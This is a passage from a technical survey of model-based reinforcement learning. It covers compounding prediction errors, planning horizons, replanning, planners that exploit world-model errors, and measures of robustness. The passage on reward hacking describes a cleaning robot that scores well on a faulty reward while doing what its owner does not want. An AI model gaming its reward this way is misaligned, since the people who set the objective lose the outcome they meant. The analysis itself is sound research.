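| Cosmos 3 | 54.0 | 26.6 | 53.1 | 33.4 |
| DreamDojo | 50.6 | 27.1 | 53.3 | 38.0 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.6 | 30.4 | 51.2 | 38.3 |
| IRASim | 49.2 | 35.0 | 55.6 | 42.1 |

The full-episode scores include the first 30 seconds, so the scores for the later predictions alone must be lower. If each second counts equally, Cosmos 3 averages about 17 after the first 30 seconds. It ranks second up to 60 seconds, but IRASim, the weakest model over the first 30, overtakes it at 70 seconds.

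Prediction errors are larger for objects than for the robot's arm. Over the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scores 89.4 for the position of the arm and 45.4 for the position of the objects, while IRASim scores 78.8 and 29.1. Every model has this gap on every type of robot and on human hands. A likely reason is that the commands largely determine where the arm goes, while an object moves only if the gripper touches it in the right way. In one recording, the gripper closes beside a piece of fruit, but the model shows a successful grasp. In another, the predicted arm follows the real one closely, but the model shows a closed drawer as open. Object errors are the most harmful kind for a planner because it chooses between actions by what they do to the objects. If the model shows a miss as a grasp, the planner has no basis for choosing a better-aimed movement.

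Some of the decline may come from later attempts being harder rather than from compounding errors. Restarting each model from a real image halfway through would be a cleaner test. Physical outcomes also do not always get worse with time. JointControlVideo, one of the human-hand models, scored 55.5 for physical state over the first 30 seconds and 56.3 over the full episode, although its object and hand positions drifted badly. Hardly any robot plans two minutes ahead without new observations, so GE-Sim 2.0's overall score of 86.1 over the first ten seconds is closer to what an agent that replans would experience.

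### Choosing how far to simulate

If errors grow with the length of a simulation, the obvious response is to simulate less far. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed when this pays. They separate two discount factors. One belongs to the task and defines the return that counts. The other, smaller or equal, is the one the agent plans with. Their bound on the loss has a part for short-sightedness,

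(γ_task − γ_plan) / ((1−γ_task)(1−γ_plan))

and a part for errors in the estimated model, which grows with 1/(1−γ_plan)² and shrinks as the agent collects more data. Planning with 0.9 when the task has 0.99 can cost up to 90 of a possible 100 in short-sightedness. But it also cuts the factor 1/(1−γ_plan)² from 10,000 to 100.

The reason is *overfitting*, the familiar problem that a flexible method fits the accidents of a small data set. An agent that plans with γ = 0 looks only at the immediate reward, so its choice doesn't depend on the dynamics at all and errors in the model can't mislead it. With γ close to 1, almost any policy can be the best one under some dynamics, so a small error in the estimated dynamics can change the agent's choice. Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, where the task had γ = 0.99 and the agent had between 5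 and 50 recorded runs of ten steps each. The best planning factor rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed below about 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps. (A related result, the safe horizon theorem, comes up in the next section.)

I would not use that number for a robot, because in random problems like these the effect of an action fades within a few steps. A short horizon does more harm when the agent has to wait for a reward. If the wrong side of the box faces the gripper, the robot must first drive around it, which brings no improvement for several steps. With γ = 0.65, a reward ten steps away counts for just over 1 percent of its value, so the robot may never set off.

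MBPO, the Dyna-style agent that did so badly in the DeepMind suite, shortens rollouts differently. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) observed that many earlier methods started every rollout at the beginning of the task, so the model had to simulate the whole task to reach its later stages. MBPO instead picks a random real state from the agent's past and simulates only k steps from there. The late stages of the task still appear in the training data, but each prediction is at most k steps from a real state.

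Their theory did not support this at first. Their first bound was best at k = 0, which means not using the model at all. It assumed that the model gets much worse as soon as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. When they measured this, the model's accuracy fell less than assumed, and less still when it was trained on more data. A revised bound using the measured rate favors a k above zero, provided the model is accurate enough.

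On the one-legged hopper in Gym, the best schedule increased the rollout length k from 1 to 15 during training, and a fixed k of 1 kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but trained a worse policy, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. Branched rollouts can't get more than k steps away from states the agent has actually visited, so the agent has to keep collecting real data from new states.

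### When short simulations do more harm

After the last simulated step, an agent like MBPO relies on its Q-function for the rest of the return, and the Q-function can be wrong too. An estimate based on H simulated steps has the form

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} + γᴴ Q(s_H, a_H)

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the Q-value at the end of a rollout has a weight of 0.99 after one step and 0.08 after 256. Short rollouts therefore rely less on the model and more on the Q-value. This is fairly safe while the agent can still act in the world, because it will try an overrated action and see that the result is worse than predicted. An agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings can't do that, and its Q-values can rise without limit for actions missing from the recordings.

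Ni and colleagues built an agent called NEUBAY that continues each rollout until the model's uncertainty exceeds the highest level found in the recorded data, which often takes 64 to 512 steps. It scored 80.1 on average across twelve datasets of simulated walking and running. When the researchers lowered the threshold to the 90th percentile of uncertainty in the data, rollouts stopped earlier, the average score fell to 22.5, and the Q-values were far too high.

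This conflicts with the hopper result less than it seems to, because Janner and colleagues used the same length everywhere, whereas NEUBAY runs long simulations only in situations similar to its model's training data. NEUBAY also uses layer normalisation and an ensemble of 100 networks, which takes much more computation than a single model. Some methods that penalise unfamiliar actions do better overall. They reached 83.6 on the same recordings, and the best model-based one scored 64.9 on a set of maze tasks, compared with NEUBAY's 28.8. Still, shorter simulations are clearly not always safer. The right length depends on whether the model or the Q-function is less reliable at that point.

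*Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) already varied the simulation length by having the agent learn how much error accumulates around each state and set its horizon there accordingly.

An agent can also look just as far ahead with fewer predictions. A *multi-step model* such as Fast-JEPA can cover 100 steps with ten predictions in a row, each spanning ten steps. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) compared chunks of 1, 5, 10 and 25 actions. Larger chunks led to smaller errors and better policies up to a length of ten. Chunks of 25 reduced the error further but did not improve the policy, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length and the agent could no longer learn well which one to choose.

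### Replanning as a reset

Replanning discards the accumulated error, because each new plan starts from a real observation. Replanning also takes computation, which *AdaReP* (2026) reduces by varying how often the agent replans. The agent replans sooner when recent predictions have been poor or the dynamics amplify small errors, and otherwise keeps its old plan.

Replanning less often may hurt performance only slightly in many tasks. In *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026), planning at every step was about 20 percent better on average than planning every five steps. Most of this gap came from a few cases in which the slower schedule failed badly. In most experiments, the choice of schedule made no substantial difference.

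Replanning more often can raise success for reasons other than correcting the model's errors. *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026) tested this on a pushing task much like the one with the box. Success rose with the frequency of replanning. But when the researchers gave the planner exact predictions, replanning every fourth step instead of every step lost about as many tasks as it had with the learned model. Exact predictions leave no model error to correct, so the gain must come at least partly from something else. The likely reasons are that frequent replanning means more search in total, and that the six-action plan always reaches a full six actions beyond the block's current position.

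When the planner used the same total computation for fewer but more thorough searches, with eight rounds per plan, replanning every fourth step did about as well as replanning every step. The difference was 0.5 tasks (interval −5.5 to +6.7), but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. In the planned comparison, the slower schedule received more candidate plans instead of more rounds, and replanning every step stayed ahead by 10.2 tasks. Whether replanning more often is better therefore remains unsettled even for this one task, and an experiment that varies only the frequency can't settle it.

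Whether a new observation helps also depends on how the agent uses it. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) distinguishes between how an error develops while the agent carries out a fixed series of actions and how it develops when the agent replans. If a small deviation grows during the series but shrinks under replanning, shorter series are a good idea. If it grows in both cases, shortening the series is not enough. This could happen to the box-pushing robot if its model reversed the direction in which off-centre pushes turn the box, because each new plan would then turn the box further.

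## Why can a longer search produce a worse plan?

A planner compares hundreds of action sequences and keeps the ones with the best predicted outcomes, so it favors sequences whose outcomes its model overestimates. Some of the sequences it keeps are good plans, but others only look good because the model is wrong about them. The more sequences the planner compares, the more chances it has to find a bad plan with a good predicted outcome.

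Suppose the planner compares pushes that would all leave the box equally far from the marker, and the model's estimates of that distance have random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm. On average, the best-looking of three pushes looks 0.85 cm better than it is, and the best-looking of 1,000 looks 3.2 cm better. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that an option chosen for having the best estimate turns out worse than estimated on average, even if each estimate is unbiased.

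If the model's errors are about the same size for every candidate, a longer search still tends to find a better plan, though not one as good as predicted. A longer search makes the plan worse when it reaches candidates that the model overrates far more than the others, and that a short search would have missed. Suppose the model wildly overrates one candidate in every 1,000. A search over 10 candidates has a 1 percent chance of including one of these, a search over 1,000 has a 63 percent chance, and a search over 10,000 is almost certain to. The cross-entropy method adds to the problem because it draws new candidates close to the best-rated old ones.

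*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026), which presents a method for repairing world models with human feedback, illustrates this with a maze. The real route to the goal takes seven steps, but the model wrongly lets the agent pass through a wall and arrive in three. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.9, the predicted return is 0.81 for the shortcut and 0.53 for the real route. If a short search never tries going through the wall, it returns the real route and the agent reaches the goal. A longer search finds the shortcut, and the agent walks into the wall. Replanning does not help, because every new plan uses the same model.

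This is *model exploitation*, choosing behaviour that the model rates as better although it is worse in the real world.

### Early cases

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent inside a learned simulation of a video game where the player dodges fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The agent discovered ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from shooting, or that made fireballs vanish as they formed. With the simulation's randomness at its lowest setting, the agent survived an average of 2,086 steps in the simulation but 193 in the real game, where a player moving at random survives 210. With much more randomness, the agent scored 918 in the simulation and 1,092 in the real game, probably because the model's mistakes no longer repeated reliably enough to exploit.

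Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, compared planning to an adversarial attack on the agent's own model, in which an input is adjusted until a network gives the wrong answer. They warned that a more efficient optimiser is more likely to find a plan that the model wrongly rates as good, and their tests on a simulated running cheetah supported this. The cross-entropy method achieved an average return of 10,955, while Adam, an optimiser that follows the model's gradients, failed completely. After they added a penalty for plans unlike the agent's past experience, both methods scored above 12,700. The problem did not appear in a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, where the model was accurate after a few attempts.

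In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) observed the same effect in latent world models. Gradient-based planners drove the model into feature values that were rare or absent in training. To counter this, the researchers kept training the model on the sequences that the planner proposed.

### When the model reverses a ranking

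Bhamidipaty and colleagues give an exact definition of model exploitation in an earlier paper, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). Let J(π) be the true expected return of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) the return that the model predicts. The model is *exploitable* if the available policies include two, π and π′, with

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

Whether a model is exploitable depends only on how it ranks policies by return. A model that predicts half the true return for every policy has large errors but is not exploitable, because the best policy still ranks first. A model with small errors can be exploitable if those errors reverse the order of two nearly equal policies.

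The paper's main theorem states that exploitation is close to unavoidable when policies can vary continuously. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. A set of policies contains an *open subset* if it includes at least one policy together with every policy whose probabilities are close enough to that policy's. On any such set, the model and the world rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The theorem therefore rules out the middle case, in which a model treats some unequal policies as equal but never reverses any.

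The proof compares the gradients of J and Ĵ. At any policy, these are the directions in which small changes to the probabilities raise the true return and the predicted return fastest. Suppose the box-pushing robot has two adjustable probabilities, how often it pushes off-centre and how often it pushes hard. The true gradient is (1, 0) and the model's is (1, 1). If the first probability is raised by a small amount and the second is lowered by twice as much, the true return rises by 1 × 1 + 0 × (−2) = 1 unit, and the predicted return changes by 1 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = −1 unit. Two policies, one a small step in this direction and the other a small step in the opposite direction, therefore form a reversed pair.

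Wherever the gradients of the two returns point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. Otherwise, the gradients point the same way throughout the open subset. Each return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities, so its behaviour in any small region determines it everywhere. The agreement therefore extends to all policies, and the two returns rank them identically.

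Restricting the agent to good policies does not avoid the problem. The theorem also covers the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best one, however small the margin, and the set of all nearly deterministic policies. It does not cover a finite set, such as the 300 sequences that a planner compares in one round. It proves that a reversed pair exists, but not whether a planner will find it or how much return the mistake would lose.

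The definition is modeled on the one for faulty rewards in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). In *reward hacking*, an agent scores well on the reward its designers wrote but badly on the one they meant. In the paper's example, a homeowner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but a cleaning robot's reward counts only the attic. The robot then prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the opposite. If the reward counts both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, even though the kitchen is still missing.

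Every case of model exploitation has a counterpart in reward hacking, because some faulty reward produces the same reversal under the true dynamics. But some cases of reward hacking have no counterpart in model exploitation. If the reward depends only on the action, and each policy always repeats a single action, the dynamics don't affect the return, so a faulty model can't mislead the agent, though a faulty reward still can. Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set of policies, apart from some degenerate cases, designers can find a simplified reward that differs from the true one without reversing its ranking of the policies. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found no such guarantee for models, but their counterexample is harmless, because every possible model ranks its three policies correctly. The general question for finite sets remains open.

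### A safe planning horizon

A reversal matters little if the two policies are almost equally good, so the paper adds a tolerance ε. A model is *ε-exploitable* if, for some policies π and π′, π is better than π′ by more than ε in the world but worse by more than ε in the model.

For this to happen, the errors in the two predicted returns must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them must exceed ε. The simulation lemma, in Lobel and Parr's version, limits how large such an error can be for a given model error δ and effective horizon. Setting that limit equal to ε and solving for the effective horizon gives the *safe horizon*:

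H = ((1+ε) + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

As long as 1/(1−γ) is no greater than H, the model cannot rank a policy above one that is better by more than ε. For ε = 1, H simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ, where δ is the model error. An error of 0.01 allows the agent to plan 11 steps ahead, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. The model therefore has to be a hundred times as accurate for the agent to look about nine times as far ahead.

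That requirement is so strict partly because ε stays fixed while the returns grow with the horizon. A gap of 1 is 9 percent of the highest possible return at 11 steps but 1 percent at 101. If the designers instead tolerate reversals of up to a tenth of the highest possible return, the same bound allows 12 steps for δ = 0.01 and about 1,100 for δ = 0.0001.

No one can improve the formula without further assumptions. Suppose the box earns 1 per step while it sits on the marker. The robot can hold it with a firm grip, which never slips, or a loose one, which has a 1 percent chance per step of losing the box for good. In the model, the two grips are swapped. At an effective horizon of 11, the firm grip is worth 11 and the loose one 10, but the model predicts 10 for the firm grip and 11 for the loose one, a gap of exactly 1 in each case.

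Most models should do much better than this worst case. The paper also compares randomly generated models of a three-state problem, where γ = 0.9 and the highest possible return is 10. A model with δ = 0.81 reversed policies by at most 0.66, while one with δ = 0.64 reversed them by up to 4.35. A model's largest error is therefore a poor guide to how badly it will mislead a planner.

These results also assume a finite number of states and actions. That assumption holds for a maze, but not when the states are camera images or the actions are pushes of any strength and direction.

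### Watching plans get worse

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often current planners exploit their models. In their main task, Wall, the agent starts in one of two rooms connected by a door and has to reach a goal in the other. The world model is DINO-WM, a latent model with a frozen image encoder. A cross-entropy planner draws 300 candidates per round and plans 25 actions ahead. An agent normally executes only the plan from the last round, but on each of 148 problems they executed the plan from every round, always from the same starting point.

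The success rate peaked at 56 percent after 11 rounds. It then fell to 39 percent after 30 rounds, the standard number, and to 28 percent after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, so by the model's estimate the plans were still improving.

They call a plan *adversarial* if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed. Their *adversarial rate* is the share of problems that the final plan fails to solve, counting only problems that the plan from at least one round solved. They measured it for three released world models (DINO-WM, LeWorldModel and JEPA-WM) and two planners. The second planner, MPPI, averages all candidate plans, giving more weight to those with better predicted outcomes.

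| World model | Task | Planner | Solved in some round | Lost by the end | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 122 | 64 | 52% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | Cross-entropy | 137 | 64 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | Cross-entropy | 152 | 25 | 16% |
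| JEPA-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 104 | 15 | 14% |
| LeWorldModel | Push-T | Cross-entropy | 178 | 15 | 8% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | 165 | 12 | 7% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | Cross-entropy | 48 | 3 | 6% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | Cross-entropy | 46 | 0 | 0% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 50 | 0 | 0% |

In Reacher, a jointed arm moves to a target. In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube, and in Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block. TwoRoom resembles Wall, and in PointMaze a ball moves through a maze. Model exploitation is common in these results but far from universal, and its rate for the same model can be 52 percent on one task and zero on another.

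The rate overstates what a planner would gain by stopping earlier, because it counts a problem as solved if any round succeeded. On Cube, the cross-entropy planner lost 25 problems it had solved in earlier rounds, but its success rate fell only four points from its peak, from 68 to 64 percent, because later rounds also solved problems that earlier ones had not.

DINO-WM's high rates on Wall come from mislabelled training data. In the images of the released data, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions record only one. DINO-WM learned from both, so it predicts only half the change in position that an action causes, and the failing plans relied on actions that were too large. The usual test of prediction error did not reveal the fault. When Tian and colleagues trained the model further on corrected positions, the cross-entropy planner's success rate rose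 to 82 percent and its adversarial rate fell to 5 percent. The two highest rates in the table may therefore reflect one faulty dataset more than a general problem with learned models. Reacher and Cube are better evidence of a general problem, since the paper reports no labelling errors there.

### Why the model's own scores miss the failures

An obvious remedy is for the agent to recognise adversarial plans before it acts. Tian and colleagues tested several warning scores on problems that the planner had already solved in at least one round. They measured the probability that a score is higher for a random failing plan than for a random successful one. This probability would be 1 for a perfect warning score and 0.5 for one that is no better than chance.

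The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example did no better than chance, and the best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63. These scores fail because the planner has already selected plans whose predicted futures look like success. The predicted end of an adversarial plan is usually a realistic scene, such as the agent standing at the goal, but the planned actions don't lead to that scene.

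Looking at the actions instead helps only a little. On Wall, the share of actions outside the range of the training data scored 0.63, and forcing every action into that range reduced the adversarial rate from 52 to 37 percent. On Cube, forcing actions into range did not change the rate, because only 3 percent of them had been outside it. The planner had combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicts.

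### When more search helps

Despite these results, a larger search can improve planning. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) compared a small search of 5 rounds with 64 candidates each to the standard 30 rounds with 300 each. With JEPA-WM and no replanning, the larger search raised success from 12.5 to 67.4 percent on Push-T and from 27.1 to 73.6 percent on Wall.

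In Zhang and Li's tests, even DINO-WM on Wall improved, with its success rate rising from 16.0 to 64.6 percent. Tian and colleagues found only 39 percent after the same number of rounds and candidates. The two groups used differently trained copies of DINO-WM and somewhat different planner settings. Zhang and Li also compared only two search sizes, so success may have peaked at a size between them.

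How much search is worthwhile depends on the model and the task. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for smaller searches that do about as well as the full one when the agent replans. LeWorldModel needed 13 percent of the full search on Cube but 80 percent on Reacher. With INTACT, a model that also proposes actions itself, using a thirtieth of the full search raised success on Reacher from 85 to 100 percent.

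A planner can also fail after a long search without exploiting any model error. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a planner with perfect predictions and a perfect search can stand still forever if it scores plans by their distance to the goal and looks only a few steps ahead. This happens because some routes first lead away from the goal, as when the robot has to go around the box to push it from the other side.

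In experiments with LeWorldModel, the usual target was the final goal, 100 to 150 actions away. Replacing it with a nearby waypoint from a recorded route raised average success from 9.2 to 59.8 percent. On all four tasks, two rounds of search towards a waypoint did better than thirty towards the final goal. When a planner fails, it therefore makes sense to check whether the predictions were wrong before blaming model exploitation.

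### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues' remedy for adversarial plans, the *round-trip check*, uses the fact that a plan comes with its actions. If the prediction is sound, the predicted states should show the effects of those actions. The check works as follows:

1. Before any planning, a small network learns from the recorded data to work backwards. It receives the features before and after a block of five actions and estimates the sum of those actions.
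2. During the search, the world model rolls out each candidate plan as usual.
3. The small network looks at each pair of consecutive predicted states and estimates which summed action would connect them.
4. The planner compares these estimates with the actions in the plan. The average squared difference is the mismatch r.
5. The planner adds the mismatch to the predicted cost ĉ and ranks the candidates by the total:

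ĉ + β · (σ(ĉ)/σ(r)) · r

Here σ is the spread of each quantity across the candidates, which puts the two quantities on the same scale, and β sets the weight given to the mismatch. Tian and colleagues chose β using about 50 separate problems.

The network estimates the sum of the actions because the states do not determine the individual actions. A gripper that moves 1 cm and then 3 cm ends up in the same place as one that moves 2 cm twice. On TwoRoom, a network could predict the sums almost perfectly, but for single actions it did no better than always guessing the average.

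The check does not have to identify every adversarial plan. It only has to add more to the cost of an adversarial plan than to that of a good one, by enough to outweigh the model's mistaken preference. This table gives the success rates in percent when the agent executes a single plan without replanning:

| Cross-entropy planner | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 rounds | 39 | 64 | 77 |
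| Stopped early | 56 | 68 | 77 |
| 30 rounds, actions kept in range | 52 | 61 | 70 |
| 60 rounds | 28 | 64 | 75 |
| 30 rounds with the check | 76 | 79 | 81 |
| 60 rounds with the check | 65 | 82 | 80 |

On Wall, the check brings success close to the 82 percent reached by the model with corrected labels, and nobody has to find the labelling error. A more familiar remedy, penalizing disagreement among five predictors, reached only 61 percent there. The check raised success most with MPPI and JEPA-WM on Wall, from 56 to 94 percent. But it only weakens the effect of overlong searches. On Wall, doubling the rounds still lowered success from 76 to 65 percent.

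The gains are smaller when the agent replans. On Cube, success rose from 70 to 81 percent, but on Wall only from 88 to 89. With replanning, the standard procedure for Wall stops each search after ten rounds, just before the plans start to get worse. A second plan can also make up for a bad first one.

The check did not significantly improve success in any of the six settings with low adversarial rates, and success was lower in five of them. With JEPA-WM on Push-T, it fell from 67 to 52 percent. It is therefore worth measuring the adversarial rate before using the check, and about 50 problems seem to be enough to do so.

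Where the rate is high, the remedy adds little computation. The world model needs no retraining, and the small network trained in 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 for Cube. Planning took 0.2 percent longer on Wall and 3.1 percent longer on Cube. The check suits tasks in which the actions in a block add up, like small movements of a gripper. On Reacher, where the actions are forces on the joints, success rose only from 37 to 41 percent.

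The check also tests only whether the actions match the predicted states, and they can match even when the prediction is wrong. In the maze, the plan contains a step to the right, and the model predicts that this step takes the agent to the other side of the wall. The small network would probably infer a step to the right from the predicted states and find no mismatch.

Tian and colleagues ran all their tests in simulators and did not try the check after a change in the dynamics. If the table became more slippery, the small network and the world model would both still reflect the old table, so they could agree on a wrong prediction. Measuring the adversarial rate on a real robot would be difficult because someone would have to put the box back in exactly the same place before each of the thirty plans.

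## How is robustness defined and measured?

*Robustness* here means how well performance holds up over a stated set of departures from the conditions in the training data. *Nominal performance* is performance without any departure. A claim that an agent is robust needs to say which departures it covers, because the box-pushing robot might still get the box to the marker if someone painted the box blue, but miss every time if someone waxed the table.

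### What can change

| What changes | In the box example | Where the trouble starts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor quality | The side camera delivers grainy pictures | The agent misjudges where the box is |
| Appearance | The box has a new colour | The encoder turns a familiar scene into unfamiliar features |
| Dynamics | The table is slippery, or the weight in the box has moved | The model starts from the right state and predicts the wrong motion |
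| Layout | A wooden bar lies between the box and the marker | Familiar physics applies in an arrangement missing from the data |
| Goal | The marker is at the other end of the table | The world model is still right, but a stored policy is out of date |
| A deliberate attacker | Someone alters the camera images to make the robot miss | The errors fall where they do the most damage |

Changes in appearance and changes in physical behavior can overlap, since a wet table both looks different and is more slippery. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts disturbances by where they enter the agent's loop. A disturbance can alter what the agent observes, how its motors carry out a command, or the environment itself. It can be constant, recur at intervals or happen once.

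Robustness tests are most informative when they change only one thing, because a failure can then be traced to that change. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) trains world models on the original versions of its arenas and tests them on seven altered ones. Most of these, such as the stretched and rotated versions of a two-door arena, change only the geometry and keep the agents, the physics and the task the same. How well a model predicts in them should therefore show whether it has learned how the agents move or memorised the original arena.

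### Six measures

Let J(π, w) be the expected return of policy π in world w. The nominal world is w₀, U is the set of changed worlds in the test, and J*(w) is the expected return of the best policy for w.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Average return | Σ p(w) J(π, w), where p(w) is the probability of each world |
| Worst-case return | the smallest J(π, w) over all w in U |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | the average return over the worst share α of episodes |
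| Retention | J(π, w) / J(π, w₀) |
| Regret | J*(w) − J(π, w) |
| Recovery time | the number of steps after a change until the return reaches, say, 90 percent of J*(w) |

The measures can disagree about which of two agents is better. Here is an invented example with two agents that push boxes, scored out of 100:

| | Nominal | Slippery table | Weight moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90 | 60 | 30 |
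| Agent B | 75 | 70 | 60 |
| Best possible | 95 | 80 | 62 |

B has the better worst-case score, 60 against 30 for A. It also keeps more of its nominal score under the two shifts, 93 and 80 percent compared with 67 and 33 percent for A.

The average depends on how often the shifts happen. If a share p of all episodes has a shift, and both shifts are equally likely, the averages are

A: 90(1−p) + 45p = 90 − 45p

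B: 75(1−p) + 65p = 75 − 10p

The two averages are equal at p = 15/35, so A has the higher average when shifts make up less than about 43 percent of episodes. A is the better choice for a factory that waxes its tables once a year, unless a bad day with A is very expensive.

CVaR lies between the average and the worst case. Suppose a fifth of episodes have a shift, and every episode ends with the score the table gives for its world. Over the worst 10 percent of episodes, A averages 30 and B averages 60. Over the worst half, A is slightly ahead, with 72 against 71, and over all episodes A leads by 81 to 73. The choice of α therefore determines whether A or B scores higher, and it has to be based on how much harm a bad episode does.

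Retention is easy to report but can mislead. A robot that scores 5 in every world has a retention of 100 percent, although it is useless in all of them. Low retention can also mean that the new world is harder for every agent. B loses 15 points when the weight moves, but even an agent that knew about the weight could score only 62, so B's regret there is just 2. B's largest regret, 20 points, is in the nominal world, where it gives up points to do well elsewhere. Regret is harder to measure because it requires knowing J*(w), or at least estimating it by training a strong agent in every changed world.

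A worst-case score is useful only if the set U is well chosen. If U includes a table so steep that the box always falls off, every agent has a worst case of zero and the measure can't be used to compare them. If U includes only mild changes, a fragile agent will look robust.

Recovery matters when the agent can observe the change and respond. *MAP* (2026) moves the target object to a different place at a random moment during a task. It then reports the success rate, the share of runs in which the agent goes to look somewhere else, and the average number of steps between the change and the end of the run. The last figure needs care. A run ends when the agent succeeds or when it has used up its steps, so a high average can come from slow successes or from failures. (LoCA, a test in the next section, also measures how agents adapt after a change.)

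### Drawing a trade-off curve

If nominal performance is plotted on the horizontal axis and worst-case performance on the vertical axis, A is at (90, 30) and B is at (75, 60). An agent at (70, 50) would be worse than B on both measures, so there would be no reason to choose it over B. An agent at (92, 61) would beat both A and B on both measures, which would show that the apparent trade-off between them was a weakness of those two designs.

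A compromise between two existing agents is an advance only if it lies above the straight line between them, because an operator can reach any point on that line by choosing between the agents at random. For example, using A in a random third of episodes and B in the rest gives an expected return of 80 in the nominal world and 50 with the weight moved. This mixture is better than an agent at (80, 45), even though neither A nor B alone beats that agent on both axes.

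A curve showing the trade-off between robustness and nominal performance should come from a single method, with one setting varied, such as the range of table frictions in training, and data and computing kept the same. If nominal performance falls as the range grows, the fall is how much performance that method gives up for robustness. Comparing two unrelated agents doesn't isolate this trade-off, because they may also differ in training data, network size and much else.

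### Why accurate predictions are a poor substitute

Measuring prediction error takes much less work than running an agent in many changed environments. But a model with lower error does not always lead to better decisions, even when the environment stays the same.

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the problem. Engineers train a model to maximize the likelihood of the recorded next states, but then use it to choose actions. In the paper's experiments, the likelihood of one-step predictions did not always correlate with how well the agent controlled the system. *Mismatched No More* adds that an inaccurate model does not always lead to bad control, because the agent may act in ways that never expose the model's errors. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues,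 2023) sorts the proposed remedies into a taxonomy.

A planner can make a better choice with a less accurate model. For example, suppose three candidate pushes would leave the box 2, 3 and 6 cm from the marker. One model predicts 12, 13 and 16 cm. Each prediction is 10 cm too high, but the planner still picks the best push because the pushes are ranked correctly. A second model predicts 2.6, 2.4 and 6 cm. Its errors are at most 0.6 cm, but it ranks the first two pushes in the wrong order, so the planner picks the second-best push.

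Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, measured how often prediction errors are harmless. They took 128 candidate plans from the last batch of a cross-entropy planner and executed each one in the simulator. Each model then chose from these same candidates, whose outcomes were now known, so differences in the search could not affect the comparison. They continued training several released world models with three recipes, which gave 18 combinations of model, task and recipe. Prediction error fell in all 18, but on the development problems the choice of plan improved significantly in only 7.

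The extra training reduced squared prediction error by 23 percent for two of the combinations, DINO-WM on Push-T and LeWorldModel on Cube. On separate test problems, DINO-WM closed 57 percent of the gap between its original choices and the choices it would have made with perfect predictions. LeWorldModel closed 8 percent, too little to distinguish from no change. On the development problems for Cube, the extra training changed 80 percent of the choices, but only 13 percent got better and 16 percent got worse.

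To explain the difference, Lu and colleagues remove the part of the error that doesn't affect how the planner ranks candidates. Adding a constant to all predicted costs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves their order unchanged. So they shift and rescale the predicted costs to fit the true ones as closely as possible, and call the remaining error the *decision-relevant residual*. If this residual is at most r for every candidate, the true cost of the planner's choice is at most 2r above that of the best candidate, because the adjusted prediction can be off by up to r for each of the two. In the small example, the second model's residual is at most 0.6 cm, so the planner's choice can be at most 1.2 cm worse than the best candidate, and is in fact 1 cm worse.

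The residual fell by 19 percent on Push-T with DINO-WM, but by only 3 percent on Cube with LeWorldModel. Over all 18 combinations, the fall in the residual had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the improvement in choices, compared with 0.61 for the fall in squared error. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two quantities rank the combinations in the same order.) I read this difference cautiously because the 18 points come from only six pairs of model and task. The measure the researchers had named in advance, how often the model orders two candidates correctly, had a rank correlation of 0.73.

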